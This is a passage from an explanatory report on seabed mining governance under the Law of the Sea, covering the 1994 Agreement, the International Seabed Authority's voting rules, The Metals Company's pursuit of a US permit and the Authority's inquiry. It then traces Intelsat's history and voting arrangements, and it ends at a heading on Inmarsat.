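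Those companies would also have to pay the Authority $500,000 to apply and $1 million a year from the start of the contract. Once production began, they could pay either 5% of the value of their metals for ten years and 12% after that, or a lower percentage plus a share of their profits that rose to 70% in the top bracket for a mature mine.

The Authority's Council, its executive body, had 36 members with one vote each. The Soviet Union and its Eastern European allies were sure of at least three seats between them, and the United States could count on one as the largest consumer of the minerals. Fifteen years after the first commercial production, a conference would review the whole system. If it could not reach consensus within five years, three-quarters of the member states could adopt and ratify changes that would bind all the others. This clause could have imposed new obligations on the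 United States without the Senate's consent, which the American constitution requires for treaties. That was probably the hardest American objection to answer.

### What the 1994 Agreement changed

By the early 1990s both sides had reasons to compromise. The Convention was due to take effect on 16 November 1994, a year after its sixtieth ratification. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission to the Council* (1994) recorded 61 ratifications as of that July, almost all by developing countries. Without a compromise, those countries would have had an Authority with very few rich members to pay for it, and the industrial countries would have been outside a treaty whose other parts they wanted. Metal prices had also been too low for anyone to start mining, so the mining they were arguing over was still a distant prospect.

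After four years of informal talks, the United Nations General Assembly adopted the *Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* on 28 July 1994 by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions. The Agreement is formally about carrying out Part XI, but it overrides the original text wherever the two conflict and cancels many of Part XI's clauses by number. Any country that has joined the Convention since then has also accepted the Agreement.

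| Matter | 1982 | 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise's first mine | Members lend the money or guarantee the debts | Members owe nothing |
| How it starts mining | Alone or with partners | Only through joint ventures |
| Technology | Contractors must supply it if the market does not | Purchase on the open market or through partners, with members' cooperation |
| Production | Nickel ceiling, with a share for the Enterprise | No ceiling and no subsidies |
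| Application fee | $500,000 | $250,000 for exploration or mining alone |
| Annual fee | $1 million from the start of the contract | Set by the Council, from the start of production |
| Payments from mining | Percentages fixed in the treaty | Rates similar to those for mines on land |
| Later changes | Three-quarters of members can bind the rest after a review | Ordinary amendment rules |

The Agreement kept the common heritage principle, the Authority's control of mining and the reserved areas. It also kept assistance for developing countries that lose income from mines on land, but funded it only from contractors' payments and voluntary contributions. Germany, Japan, France and Britain had joined by 1997. The United States signed the Agreement in 1994 and was a provisional member of the Authority until 1998, but the Senate has never approved either treaty.

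### Three votes out of 36

The Agreement kept the Council's 36 seats and gave each member one vote, unlike Intelsat, where votes depended on investment and use. But it divided members into chambers, and a majority in any chamber can block a decision. Three chambers have only four members each, representing the largest consumers or importers of the minerals, the largest investors in seabed mining, and the main exporters from mines on land. The developing countries among the remaining members form a single, larger chamber. The consumers' chamber reserves a seat for the country that had the largest economy in November 1994, the United States, if it joins and wants the seat.

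When the Council cannot reach consensus, it normally needs a two-thirds majority, with no chamber opposed. The examples assume that all 36 members vote.

| For | Against | Where the opponents sit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 3 | All among the four investors | Blocked |
| 33 | 3 | One in each four-member chamber | Passes |
| 24 | 12 | No majority in any chamber | Passes |
| 23 | 13 | Anywhere | Fails |

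Three investor countries can therefore block something that the other 33 members want. Developing countries can use the same rule, but if their chamber has 20 members, eleven must object.

Mining companies get even more protection when they apply for contracts. If the Authority's expert body, the Legal and Technical Commission, recommends approval, the Council can reject the application only by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in every chamber. Two members of a four-member chamber can block a rejection, so an application could succeed even if the other 34 countries on the Council voted to reject it. If the Council does nothing, the application normally succeeds after 60 days.

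The Agreement left in place a 1982 rule that the Council must adopt mining regulations by consensus, defined as the absence of any formal objection. Any one of the 36 members can therefore hold them up, although there is a two-year deadline once a country requests them. The five largest contributors to the budget also have strong influence over spending, because they sit on a Finance Committee that takes substantive decisions by consensus, and the Council and Assembly must base their financial decisions on its recommendations.

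The 1982 rules already favoured applicants. Once the Commission had recommended a plan, the Council could reject it only by consensus, not counting the applicant's own government. The 1994 negotiators made rejection slightly easier, but they also made it easier to block most other decisions.

### The Enterprise in 2026

Thirty-two years later, the Enterprise has not mined anything. According to the International Seabed Authority's *Report on activities related to the Enterprise* (2026), it consists of an interim director general and one research assistant, who work inside the Authority's secretariat. They follow metal prices, attend conferences, comment on draft regulations and look for partners.

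The Council must consider making the Enterprise independent when someone applies to mine jointly with it, or when the Council approves another company's mining plan. It must then make the Enterprise independent if it finds that joint ventures with it accord with "sound commercial principles", a phrase that neither treaty defines. Three of the four investors could probably block such a finding, even though their own companies might compete with the Enterprise.

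Nautilus Minerals, a Canadian company, proposed a joint venture in 2012, and Poland proposed another in 2018, but neither led to an operation. In September 2025 the interim director general presented a draft joint venture agreement to mining contractors in Goa. He has since held talks with a private contractor and calls those talks very encouraging. According to the International Seabed Authority report, the lack of mining regulations still deters some potential partners.

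In a joint venture, the partner would bring the money and technology and the Enterprise would bring a reserved area. But a company can also get a reserved area by finding a developing country to sponsor it. Since 2011, companies sponsored by Nauru, Tonga, Kiribati, Singapore, the Cook Islands, China and Jamaica have taken up reserved areas in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone. Some of these companies are state-owned, but The Metals Company (TMC), based in Canada when the contracts began, came to own the two sponsored by Nauru and Tonga. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reports that these two subsidiaries took the Authority to an international tribunal in June 2026 over its inquiry into whether they were complying with their contracts.

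This use of reserved areas is lawful if developing countries really control the companies. The sponsors can earn fees and taxes from them. In 2011 the tribunal's seabed chamber, answering questions that arose from Nauru's plans, held that developing countries have the same general duties as other sponsors, and it warned against sponsoring states "of convenience". The Authority has generally given more weight to a company's nationality and its sponsor's legal control over it than to who owns the shares. Members were still discussing what effective control means in July 2026, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026).

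The Enterprise has done little to keep the reserved areas for itself. On 8 September 2025 the Authority's Secretary-General received notice that Impossible Metals Bahrain, an affiliate of an American start-up, had applied for some of them. The next day the Enterprise's interim director general said he had no objection. He had one assistant and no money, so he could hardly have offered to mine there instead. But every area that goes to a sponsored company leaves the Enterprise with less to offer a partner.

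It may lose more to companies that bypass the Authority. The interim director general reported in May 2026 that applications made outside the Convention overlapped with about 80,000 square kilometres of reserved areas, the size of the southern area in the example above. The United States, where TMC has applied for permits, does not recognise the Authority's exclusive right to grant them.

The company that originally surveyed a reserved area has first refusal on any joint venture with the Enterprise there. If the Enterprise does not apply to use the area within fifteen years, the company can apply instead, provided it offers the Enterprise a partnership in good faith. The fifteen years start when the Authority reserves the area or when the Enterprise becomes independent, whichever is later. Since the Enterprise is not independent, the period has not started, even for areas reserved decades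 ago.

### Rescue or surrender?

The 1994 Agreement looks like a rescue if the alternative was an Authority without money. The industrial countries had made clear that they would not pay, so under the original terms the countries that had ratified the Convention would have had to finance a deep-sea mine largely by themselves, when no private company thought mining worthwhile. The promises that the Agreement cancelled were therefore worth much less than they seemed. In exchange, the Authority got members who could pay its running costs, and the Convention has grown to about 170 parties.

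It looks more like a surrender if the Convention was a single bargain. Developing countries had accepted rules that naval powers wanted, such as free passage through international straits, in a package that included the Enterprise. In 1983 Reagan announced that the United States would follow the navigation rules without joining the Convention. The industrial countries then had much of what they wanted and could wait for better seabed terms. The seabed kept its legal status as common heritage, but developing countries lost the guaranteed means of mining it for themselves.

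The financial case for a rescue is stronger. While the United States stayed outside the treaty, no clause could have forced it to lend to the Enterprise, and the nickel ceiling protected land producers more than it helped poor countries. But instead of leaving the Enterprise with no income, the negotiators could have replaced the loans with a small share in every commercial mine. The Authority later adopted something similar for two other types of seabed mineral, letting applicants offer the Enterprise a stake of at least 20% in a future joint venture instead of a reserved area.

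The bargain over voting was also uneven. Developing countries accepted a rule that gives a few industrial countries lasting power to block decisions, partly to bring in the United States, which has still not joined.

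## Can states and companies bypass the Seabed Authority?

The International Seabed Authority has never issued a mining contract, and The Metals Company (TMC) has tried two ways of getting permission to mine sooner. In 2021 Nauru, which sponsors a TMC subsidiary, used a treaty deadline to pressure the Authority. In 2025 TMC turned to the United States, which has never joined the Authority and has its own law on deep-sea mining.

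### The two-year rule

The 1994 Agreement includes what diplomats call the two-year rule. If a company plans to apply for a mining contract, its government can ask the Authority's Council to finish the mining regulations, and the Council then has two years to adopt them. If the Council misses the deadline and someone applies, it must still "consider and provisionally approve" the applicant's plan, using the treaty itself and any rules it has provisionally adopted. Nauru (now officially Naoero) made this request in June 2021 on behalf of Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), TMC's subsidiary. The deadline fell on 9 July 2023.

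Before Nauru's request, a government that opposed mining could block it by refusing to agree to the regulations, because the Council adopts them by consensus and nobody could mine without them. After the deadline, the same refusal might lead to mining under hardly any rules.

Suppose a government that wants no mining values that outcome at 10, mining under strict rules at 6, and mining without rules at 0. If blocking the regulations would certainly prevent mining, the government should block them. If the Council might have to approve a mine anyway, blocking is better only while the chance of that is below 40%. Nauru's request worked by raising that chance, which gave governments opposed to mining a reason to help write the rules.

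Opponents of mining replied that a duty to "consider" a plan must include the option of refusing it, or the word would mean nothing, though supporters could answer that this reading makes "approve" meaningless. The deadline passed without regulations, and later that month the Council declared that nobody should mine commercially until it had adopted them. It set a new, non-binding target of 2025. These steps made approval without rules less likely, and so reduced the pressure, but did not settle how the Council would handle an actual application. Michael Lodge, then the Authority's Secretary-General, said the Council would deal with things as they came up, according to Metro Vaartha's *Deep sea bed*.

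NORI never tested the point. It planned to apply in June 2025, but TMC announced its American plans that March, the day before a Council meeting ended.

### An unfinished code

The Authority has been working on the mining regulations, usually called the mining code, since 2014. The two-year rule sped up the work, and by July 2025 the Council had been through a full draft twice. But according to IISD's *ISA Council to Engage in Intersessional Work on Deep Sea Mining Code*, the text was still "heavily bracketed", which means governments had not agreed on much of the wording.

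In early 2026 Leticia Carvalho, Lodge's successor, said she wanted to finish the code by the end of the year. Grist's *Indigenous rights, the environment, and international law* says this reversed her earlier view that the code could take several years, and was partly a reaction to American policy. It also quotes a campaigner who counted more than 30 unresolved disagreements. By July that was no longer possible. Pradeep Singh of the Oceano Azul Foundation told Mongabay that nobody thought the Council was ready to adopt the code in 2026. Governments still could not agree whether it should cover only nodules or also the minerals on underwater mountains and around hydrothermal vents. They chose not to hold an extra meeting in October and will resume in March 2027.

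Money is one of the harder problems because the same income has to fund both benefit-sharing and help for countries with mines on land. In July 2026 the campaign group Oceans North cited a report by independent consultants which found that South Africa, Indonesia, the Philippines and the Democratic Republic of the Congo could each lose hundreds of millions of dollars a year in mining taxes. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin quotes the report's conclusion that the Authority could not pay compensation and have anything left to share. If that is right, the system would leave some poor countries worse off when working as planned.

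The delay also affects the companies that have stayed with the Authority. Sissel Eriksen, who chairs its Legal and Technical Commission, told the Council that many contractors had spent much less on exploration than they had projected. These contractors blamed the lack of mining regulations.

### Calls for a pause

Nauru's request also helped opponents of deep-sea mining to organise. In June 2022 Palau and Fiji launched an alliance of countries calling for a moratorium on mining, and other governments asked for a "precautionary pause" until scientists know more about the damage it would do. The group had grown to 32 countries by August 2024, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin counted 46, out of 172 member states, by the end of July 2026. blue News' *Deep-sea mining* (2026) names Mauritius, Mozambique and the Congo as recent additions.

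These countries have never won a formal moratorium. The July 2025 meetings ended without one, although Palau's president, Surangel Whipps Jr., urged delegates to follow principle and not "artificial deadlines" (allAfrica's *Governments Leave ISA Negotiations Without Promised Ocean Action* (2025)). Those on the Council can still get most of what they want by withholding consent to the code, but this restrains only companies that want the Authority's permission. A company with an American permit could mine while competitors seeking the Authority's permission waited.

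Some governments and industry supporters want the Authority to finish the code quickly. In July 2026 China, Japan, India and Russia opposed starting an overdue review of how the Authority works because they thought it would take time away from the code. Emma Wilson of the Deep Sea Conservation Coalition told Grist that adopting the code would not bring "unilateral actors" back and that the Authority should not race them.

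Wilson is probably right about TMC, which has little reason to come back if Washington offers it a larger area sooner. Finishing the code might still keep the next company from leaving, and it would weaken the argument that the Authority has had its chance and failed.

### The contest for Secretary-General

Critics also accused the Authority's secretariat of favouring the industry. In August 2022 The New York Times reported that the secretariat had given TMC's predecessor data identifying valuable reserved areas. The Authority and the company said they had followed the rules. In March 2023 a German minister, Franziska Brantner, wrote to Lodge accusing him of taking sides against governments that wanted to slow down. Lodge rejected the accusation as unsubstantiated.

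Lodge ran for a third term in 2024 as Kiribati's candidate, against Carvalho, a Brazilian oceanographer and former regulator. That July, The New York Times reported that Kiribati's ambassador had suggested she withdraw in return for a senior job in the secretariat. Lodge said he had no part in any such offer. The newspaper also reported complaints that he and a deputy had misused the Authority's money, and he denied misusing it. Carvalho won by 79 votes to 34 and took office in January 2025.

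Lodge had a reasonable defence against the general charge of bias, since the treaty requires the Authority to organise mining as well as restrain it. That dual role also explains why people distrusted the secretariat. It handles confidential survey data and advises governments on the rules, and the Authority would one day be funded partly by payments from mines. In July 2026 the Council discussed a general policy to protect whistle-blowers. Many members wanted to ask the UN Ethics Office how it could help, and the African Group suggested considering an independent ethics office inside the Authority as well.

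### A permit from Washington

Congress passed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act in 1980, two years before the Law of the Sea Convention was finished. The Act treats mining beyond national jurisdiction as a freedom of the high seas, like fishing or laying cables. Under this theory, nobody owns the deep seabed, and anyone may take minerals from it if they show reasonable regard for other users. The United States claims no sovereignty there, only authority over its own citizens and companies. Congress meant the Act to be temporary until a treaty was in place, but the Senate never approved the treaty and the Act stayed in force.

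The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), an agency of the Commerce Department, issues the exploration licences and commercial recovery permits. In 1984 it licensed four groups of companies to explore. No company had received a recovery permit by November 2026.

An American permit gives weaker protection than a contract with the Authority. It excludes only other Americans and citizens of countries that have agreed to recognise American permits. Under the American theory, a Chinese ship would be just as free to collect nodules from the same site, subject to the duty of reasonable regard.

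On 24 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Unleashing America's Offshore Critical Minerals and Resources", directing agencies to speed up permits on the American continental shelf and beyond it. The aim was to make the country less dependent on rivals for metals. Within a week TMC applied through an American subsidiary, TMC USA, because only American citizens and companies can get permits under the Act.

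In January 2026 NOAA changed its regulations so that a company with enough data could apply for an exploration licence and a recovery permit together. The Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) says TMC USA filed a consolidated application the next day. The application enlarged the area TMC wanted to mine from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres. The Metals Company's *NOAA Determines TMC USA’s Consolidated Deep-Seabed Mining Application is in Full Compliance* (2026) estimates that the area holds 619 million tonnes of wet nodules. Parts of it overlap with areas where NORI and another TMC subsidiary, Tonga Offshore Mining Limited (TOML), hold exploration contracts from the Authority.

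Three other companies, SeaX, American Metal Resources and American Deep Sea Minerals, have applied for exploration licences in the same part of the Pacific as TMC, according to The Legal 500. It adds that nine companies are reportedly in talks with the administration.

### Compliance, certification, licence and permit

NOAA has not yet given TMC permission to explore or mine, although some headlines suggest it has. A finding of "full compliance" means that an application contains the required information. NOAA then consults the public and other agencies and decides whether to certify that the applicant meets the Act's requirements. If it does, it can draft an environmental impact statement and the terms of a licence or permit. It makes a final decision after more public comments.

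TMC USA has two applications in progress, for areas that it calls USA-A and USA-B.

| Stage | USA-A: exploration and mining | USA-B: exploration only |
|---|---|---|
| Public notice of the application | August 2026 | December 2025 |
| Certification | Still to come in August 2026 | May 2026 |
| Exploration licence | TMC expects a decision by mid-December 2026 | Environmental review began in August 2026 |
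| Recovery permit | TMC expects a decision by mid-December 2026 | Not part of the application |

NOAA found the USA-A application fully compliant on 28 April 2026, but WorkBoat points out that this was not approval. A month later NOAA certified the application for USA-B, an area of about 122,000 square kilometres. Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026) describes the certification correctly, but its headline is wrong. A licence for USA-B would let TMC survey the area for ten years with ships, underwater vehicles, sonar and devices that lift out blocks of sediment, but not mine it.

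American officials have also been imprecise. At the Council meeting in July 2026, the American delegate said that the United States had so far only announced that it had received applications. NOAA had not approved any licence, but it had certified the USA-B application in May, as it confirmed in a letter of 30 July reproduced in the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Informational Report 5* (2026).

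On 30 September 2026 the Conservation Council for Hawaiʻi and the Center for Biological Diversity sued NOAA over that certification, claiming that the agency had failed to let the public see the studies and other material behind the application. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) calls the certification the first of its kind under President Trump. The case concerns exploration in USA-B, so a victory for the plaintiffs would not by itself stop the application to mine USA-A, but it could make NOAA more careful about what it publishes.

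TMC said in May that it expected the USA-A process to finish by the end of March 2027. On 9 November it brought that date forward to mid-December 2026, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). The company's new forecast looks ambitious. NOAA held a public hearing on the application only on 13 October. According to the Environmental Law Institute's summary of the rules, NOAA has up to 180 days after certification just to propose terms and publish a draft environmental statement, though it may work faster.

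The recently announced exploration leases in American federal waters are separate from the permit and do not bypass the Authority, which has no power over seabed under American jurisdiction. Tomassoni (2026), in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, reported on 20 November that a private company had bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres (about 127,000 square kilometres) of these waters.

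### The Authority's inquiry

When TMC announced its plans in March 2025, Carvalho warned that any unilateral mining would violate international law. The Authority could not investigate TMC USA, which has no contract with it, so on 21 July 2025 its Council instead asked for an inquiry into contractors that might be breaking their obligations, which include accepting the Authority's control of mining.

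In January 2026 Carvalho wrote to all 21 contractors, asking them to report anything that could lead to a breach. None reported a problem, and two told her that the request was unlawful. In March the Legal and Technical Commission identified two contractors, NORI and TOML, for closer attention, and NORI had until 31 May to answer the Commission's questions. NORI asked what the legal basis for the questions was, and the chair replied that the Commission was not in session.

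On 5 June NORI and TOML took the Authority to the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. They asked the judges to suspend the inquiry. The Authority asked them to reject every request and make the companies pay its costs. On 18 July the Chamber gave neither side what it had asked for. It unanimously let the inquiry continue but ordered the Authority to respect due process and explain its procedures and questions, so that NORI could answer them properly (ITLOS's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry* (2026)).

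TMC welcomed the order as a victory for the rule of law. The International Seabed Authority replied in its *Statement on the orders delivered by the Seabed Disputes Chamber* (2026) that the inquiry "remains in effect". Hong (2026), in *Before Exploitation Begins*, reads the decision as preserving the Authority's power to supervise contractors while adding procedural limits. The order seems fair, because a regulator that asks a company to disprove an accusation should be able to tell it what the accusation is.

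Two days later the Council extended NORI's exploration contract for five years, just before the fifteen-year term ran out. Several European governments said the extension did not prejudge the inquiry. Louisa Casson of Greenpeace called it a "dangerous precedent". NORI had met the criteria for renewal, and the Authority had promised the Chamber that it would treat the application separately, so a refusal would probably have led to another lawsuit. But the extension also let TMC pursue an American permit while keeping NORI's contract with the Authority.

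In its main complaint against NORI, Greenpeace argued that NORI and TOML had surveyed the seabed under contracts from the Authority, and that TMC USA then used the results to apply to NOAA for the same area. TMC says that its application draws on more than a decade of research. But NORI and TMC USA are separate companies with the same parent, and NORI has not applied to NOAA, so the Authority would have to show that NORI broke its own contract by helping TMC USA.

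The inquiry is also slow. The Council has given the Commission until the end of its mid-2027 session to provide the contractors with the information the Chamber ordered. NOAA could issue a mining permit months before then.

### Is the American route lawful?

The American case starts from the rule that a treaty binds only the states that join it. Before the Convention, no treaty prohibited deep-sea mining, and freedom of the seas was the general principle. The United States can also point to its objections since the early 1980s, because a country that objects to a rule of customary law while it is forming, and keeps objecting, is generally not bound by it.

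Opponents argue that the ban on claiming the seabed has become customary law, which binds states whether or not they sign treaties. Almost every coastal state has joined the Convention, and the United States voted in 1970 for a UN declaration that the deep seabed is the common heritage of mankind. American lawyers answer that the declaration left the meaning of that phrase to a future treaty. But the United States has not been entirely consistent in its objection, since it was a provisional member of the Authority in the 1990s. Perkins Coie's *Critical Minerals At A Critical Point* (2026) notes that the United States also relies on much of the rest of the Convention as customary law.

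Countries also disagree about what counts as a claim. The United States says a permit only regulates its own companies. But a permit that reserves 65,000 square kilometres for one company and lets it sell whatever it finds may look to another country much like a claim to the resources.

The opponents seem to have the better argument about what most states believe the law is, and the United States has a fairly good argument that it never accepted that law. No court is likely to settle the dispute soon. The Chamber has no jurisdiction over the United States without its consent, and in 1986 the United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction.

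The Authority could ask the Chamber for an advisory opinion, which would not be binding. In July 2026 Carvalho put three draft questions to the Assembly, including whether the ban on appropriating the seabed has become customary law. Russia supported the request. China supported it in principle, but also wanted to ask directly whether a non-member breaks international law by acting alone, and what the Authority may do about it. Singapore, Brazil, Tonga and others thought the draft had come too late or was not ready. Antigua and Barbuda warned that a narrow opinion could weaken the Authority. The Assembly postponed the decision until 2027, with Malta coordinating work on the questions.

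The hesitation is understandable, because if the judges found that the ban binds only members, the United States would have a ruling in its favour from the Authority's own court. Until someone asks the judges, the Authority can keep saying that the law is clear.

### Sanctions

The Authority can do very little to the United States. It cannot suspend a country that is not a member, and the United States could veto any action in the UN Security Council. Other governments can protest, restrict trade or refuse to cooperate on other matters, though this would do them some harm. They could also send ships to interfere with the mining, but few would risk a confrontation with the American navy over nodules.

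TMC is more exposed because it still has contracts to lose. The Authority can warn or fine NORI and TOML, and in serious cases suspend or cancel their contracts, although the two companies can challenge penalties before the Chamber. If the contracts were cancelled, TMC would lose its route back to an internationally recognised mine. That threat is strong while the American permit is uncertain, but it would be much weaker if TMC got the permit and banks were willing to lend against it. The Deep Sea Conservation Coalition has suggested a blacklist of companies involved in unlawful mining, which could also deter their partners.

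The treaty's strongest obligations fall on the Authority's own members. They must not recognise rights to seabed minerals that anyone acquires outside the system, and must ensure that the companies they sponsor comply. If a member grossly and persistently violates these rules, the Assembly can suspend its membership rights, but only after the Chamber has found a violation and the Council has recommended suspension.

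Nauru may become the test case. According to Greenpeace, NORI will make payments to Nauru's government if TMC USA mines under American law. Nauru says its priority is to protect its role as a sponsoring state and keep the system fair and workable (PINA (2026)). It can argue that it is only protecting itself from a decision made elsewhere if the payments compensate it for lost royalties, but a reward for cooperating would be much harder to reconcile with its duties. Either way, any penalty would depend on the Council being willing to punish a very small island state for something the United States had authorised.

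Members can also act against their own companies without waiting for the Authority. TMC depends on foreign partners, including Allseas, a Swiss-based offshore company that converted the mining ship, and Korea Zinc, a South Korean metals company that has invested in TMC. Switzerland and South Korea are both members. Some countries already have suitable laws. Britain, for example, makes it an offence for a British company to mine the deep seabed without a British licence. A government could extend such a law to companies that supply ships, loans or insurance.

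Buyers would be harder to police. A customs officer can recognise a shipload of nodules and could hold it while a court decided who owned it. Once a smelter turns the nodules into nickel and copper, the metal looks like any other, and a factory in Germany or Japan might buy it without knowing where it came from. Member states would therefore have to stop the nodules before processing, which they could not do if TMC shipped them straight to a smelter in the United States.

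## Why were Intelsat and Inmarsat turned into private companies?

Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, owned a working system, unlike the Seabed Authority's mining company, which owns no ships and has never mined anything. Intelsat's system began carrying telephone calls and television between continents in 1965 and had almost no competitors for over a decade. Inmarsat, a similar organisation based in London, provided satellite links to ships from 1982. Inmarsat became a private company in 1999 and Intelsat in 2001. Governments kept a small public body in each case to hold the company to certain public duties.

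### COMSAT and its partners

Intelsat began as an American project. In 1961 President Kennedy wanted a quick success in the space race, and the United States was ahead of the Soviet Union in communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which presents Intelsat as one model to consider for an international AI project, adds that officials were also worried about AT&T, which carried almost all international calls from the United States. They expected that it would otherwise build its own system for the profitable routes to Europe and leave out poor countries.

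In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private company, to build a global satellite system with other countries. Telephone and telegraph companies held half its shares and the public held the other half. The President appointed three of its fifteen directors. European governments considered a rival system but lacked the technology, so they negotiated as a bloc with the Americans.

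Under the interim agreement of August 1964, in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), each government signed a second, commercial agreement or named a telecommunications company to sign it. These "signatories" paid quotas of the system's cost, which the negotiators estimated at $200 million, and jointly owned the satellites and their control stations in the same percentages. The quotas reflected how much each country would probably use the system, judging by its international telephone traffic.

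Members built and owned their own ground stations, but a committee of signatories had to approve each station before it could use the satellites. The committee also divided up capacity and set the charges.

Nobody can physically guard a satellite 36,000 kilometres up, so the nearest thing to custody is control of the stations that send it commands. COMSAT, the largest owner, had this control as the system's manager. It chose the contractors and signed contracts in its own name, but needed the committee's approval for any contract above $500,000.

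COMSAT had to buy the best equipment at the best price. It would try to spread the work among member countries in proportion to their quotas only when bids were comparable. Within the system, members could use inventions made under these contracts without paying royalties. Intelsat's first satellite, Early Bird, went up in April 1965, and the system reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

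### The 1964 voting rules

Each signatory had votes equal to its quota. When new members joined, everyone else's quota shrank in proportion, but the newcomers together could never hold more than 17%.

| | Votes at the start (%) | Votes with newcomers at their limit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| Fifteen European signatories | 30.5 | 25.3 |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | 7.1 |
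| Newcomers | 0 | 17.0 |

Forethought gives the American share as 60.1%, with a minimum of 50.5%. The treaty lists it as 61.0%, which must be right, because a share starting at 60.1% could have fallen below that minimum, to just under half.

Ordinary decisions needed a majority of the votes cast. The United States could pass them alone, as long as the other members at the meeting had at least 8.5 votes between them. Fourteen kinds of major decision, including the type of satellite, the budget, the charges and large contracts, needed 12.5 votes more than the largest member had, which at the start meant 73.5 votes. The United States could block any of these decisions. The Europeans could also block them if they voted together, because Canada, Australia and Japan could add only 8.5 votes to the American total.

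However, the Europeans could not block everything for long. If the committee had not agreed after sixty days on the satellites for the first global network, or on its budgets, contracts and launches, the required margin dropped from 12.5 to 8.5, which was exactly what the three non-European allies together had.

Forethought concludes that the larger margin meant the United States needed some European votes, but this was guaranteed only at the start. Once newcomers held 17%, the United States could have got the extra 12.5 votes from them instead. In practice, the committee made most decisions unanimously.

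### The 1973 settlement

The Europeans accepted these terms because they were temporary. The interim agreement required a new negotiation, and everyone expected the American lead to have shrunk by then. The permanent agreement took effect in February 1973 (*Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"*, United Nations Treaty Series, 1981).

Intelsat itself now owned the satellites, and each signatory had to hold a financial stake in it that matched its share of total use. Intelsat charged everyone the same rate for the same type of service. A director general took over management from COMSAT, which stayed on as a contractor until early 1979. Intelsat had to invite bids from any country, and if several were equally good, it would choose the one that did most to encourage worldwide competition.

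No member of the Board of Governors could cast more than 40% of the votes, however much its country used the system. The other governors shared any excess equally. The Board could pass an important decision in two ways:

- at least four governors voted for it and held two-thirds of the votes between them; or
- all but three of the governors voted for it, whatever their share of the votes.

If the Board had 25 governors and the American governor held 40% of the votes, the American could prevent a two-thirds majority alone, but 22 of the other 24 governors could still pass the decision. To block it, the American would need three allies, however small their countries. The United States had lost its veto, though the other members could overrule it only if nearly all of them agreed. Governments also met in an assembly, where each had one vote. The assembly dealt with general policy and could mostly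 only make recommendations to the Board.

### A monopoly without a ban

The agreement referred to a single global system but did not forbid others. A member that wanted a separate satellite system for international calls first had to consult Intelsat's assembly, which assessed whether the new satellites would interfere with Intelsat's signals or cause it "significant economic harm". The assembly had six months to give its findings, which were only recommendations. For purely domestic systems, Intelsat could comment on technical interference but not on lost business.

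This rule is much weaker than Euratom's, under which a fuel contract is void without the Supply Agency's signature. Intelsat's monopoly depended on practical barriers. A rival satellite company needed permission at both ends of each international route, usually from governments whose telephone companies part-owned Intelsat. It also needed a rocket, and at first the United States was the only Western country that could launch large communications satellites.

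France and West Germany ran into the second barrier with their Symphonie satellite. The United States agreed to launch it in 1974 only on condition that it remained experimental and did not compete commercially with Intelsat. This condition helped persuade European governments to fund their own rocket, Ariane.

### PanAmSat and fibre-optic cables

The Soviet Union started its own organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small. Domestic satellite systems took some of Intelsat's business in the 1970s, and regional systems such as Eutelsat and Arabsat took more in the 1980s. In 1984 President Reagan decided that private international systems were in the American national interest. The United States at first protected Intelsat's main business by barring these systems from connecting to the public telephone network.

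In 1988 PanAmSat became the first private company to start launching a global satellite network. The first fibre-optic cable across the Atlantic opened the same year, and over the next decade cables took most of the telephone traffic on busy routes.

Intelsat charged the same price on every route, so rivals could undercut it on the routes that cost least to serve. Suppose, with invented figures, that it sells 90 circuits on busy routes, which cost it $100 each, and 10 on quiet routes, which cost it $300 each. Its total cost is $12,000, so it breaks even by charging $120 per circuit. A rival then offers circuits on the busy routes alone for $110. If Intelsat keeps its price, it loses those customers and is left with the expensive routes. If it matches the rival's price, it must charge $110 on the quiet routes too, and it loses $1,000. Forethought gives this problem as a main reason why rich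 countries stopped supporting Intelsat. Competition for rich countries' traffic was also lowering prices for poor countries, at the owners' expense.

### Did members keep competitors out?

Private satellite companies complained that Intelsat was immune from lawsuits and often paid no tax, according to *Intelsat Privatization and the Implementation of the ORBIT Act* (2004), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditing agency. Their more serious complaint was about conflicts of interest, because a state telephone company could own part of Intelsat, buy capacity from it, and influence whether a rival got a licence.

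PanAmSat sued COMSAT under American antitrust law in 1989, alleging that COMSAT had conspired with foreign signatories to shut it out. In 1991 a federal appeals court held that COMSAT was immune for anything it did as the American representative in Intelsat. PanAmSat could still sue over COMSAT's conduct as an ordinary telephone carrier, but lost that claim too. The courts never decided whether the signatories had conspired within Intelsat.

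When GAO interviewed five satellite companies in 2004, none knew of Intelsat trying to get exclusive access to a country or to block competitors. Some blamed governments that favoured domestic satellites or were slow to issue licences. Others pointed to old business ties and to equipment customers had already bought to use with Intelsat. GAO also found that Intelsat was the only provider in some countries because there was too little traffic to attract anyone else.

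These interviews took place three years after privatisation, so they are weak evidence about the 1980s. The complaint looks well founded against some member governments, especially given the American conditions on Symphonie and the limits on telephone traffic. It is weaker against the organisation itself, which had no power to forbid a rival system, although an organisation can keep rivals out without that power if its owners also license its competitors.

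### Inmarsat goes first

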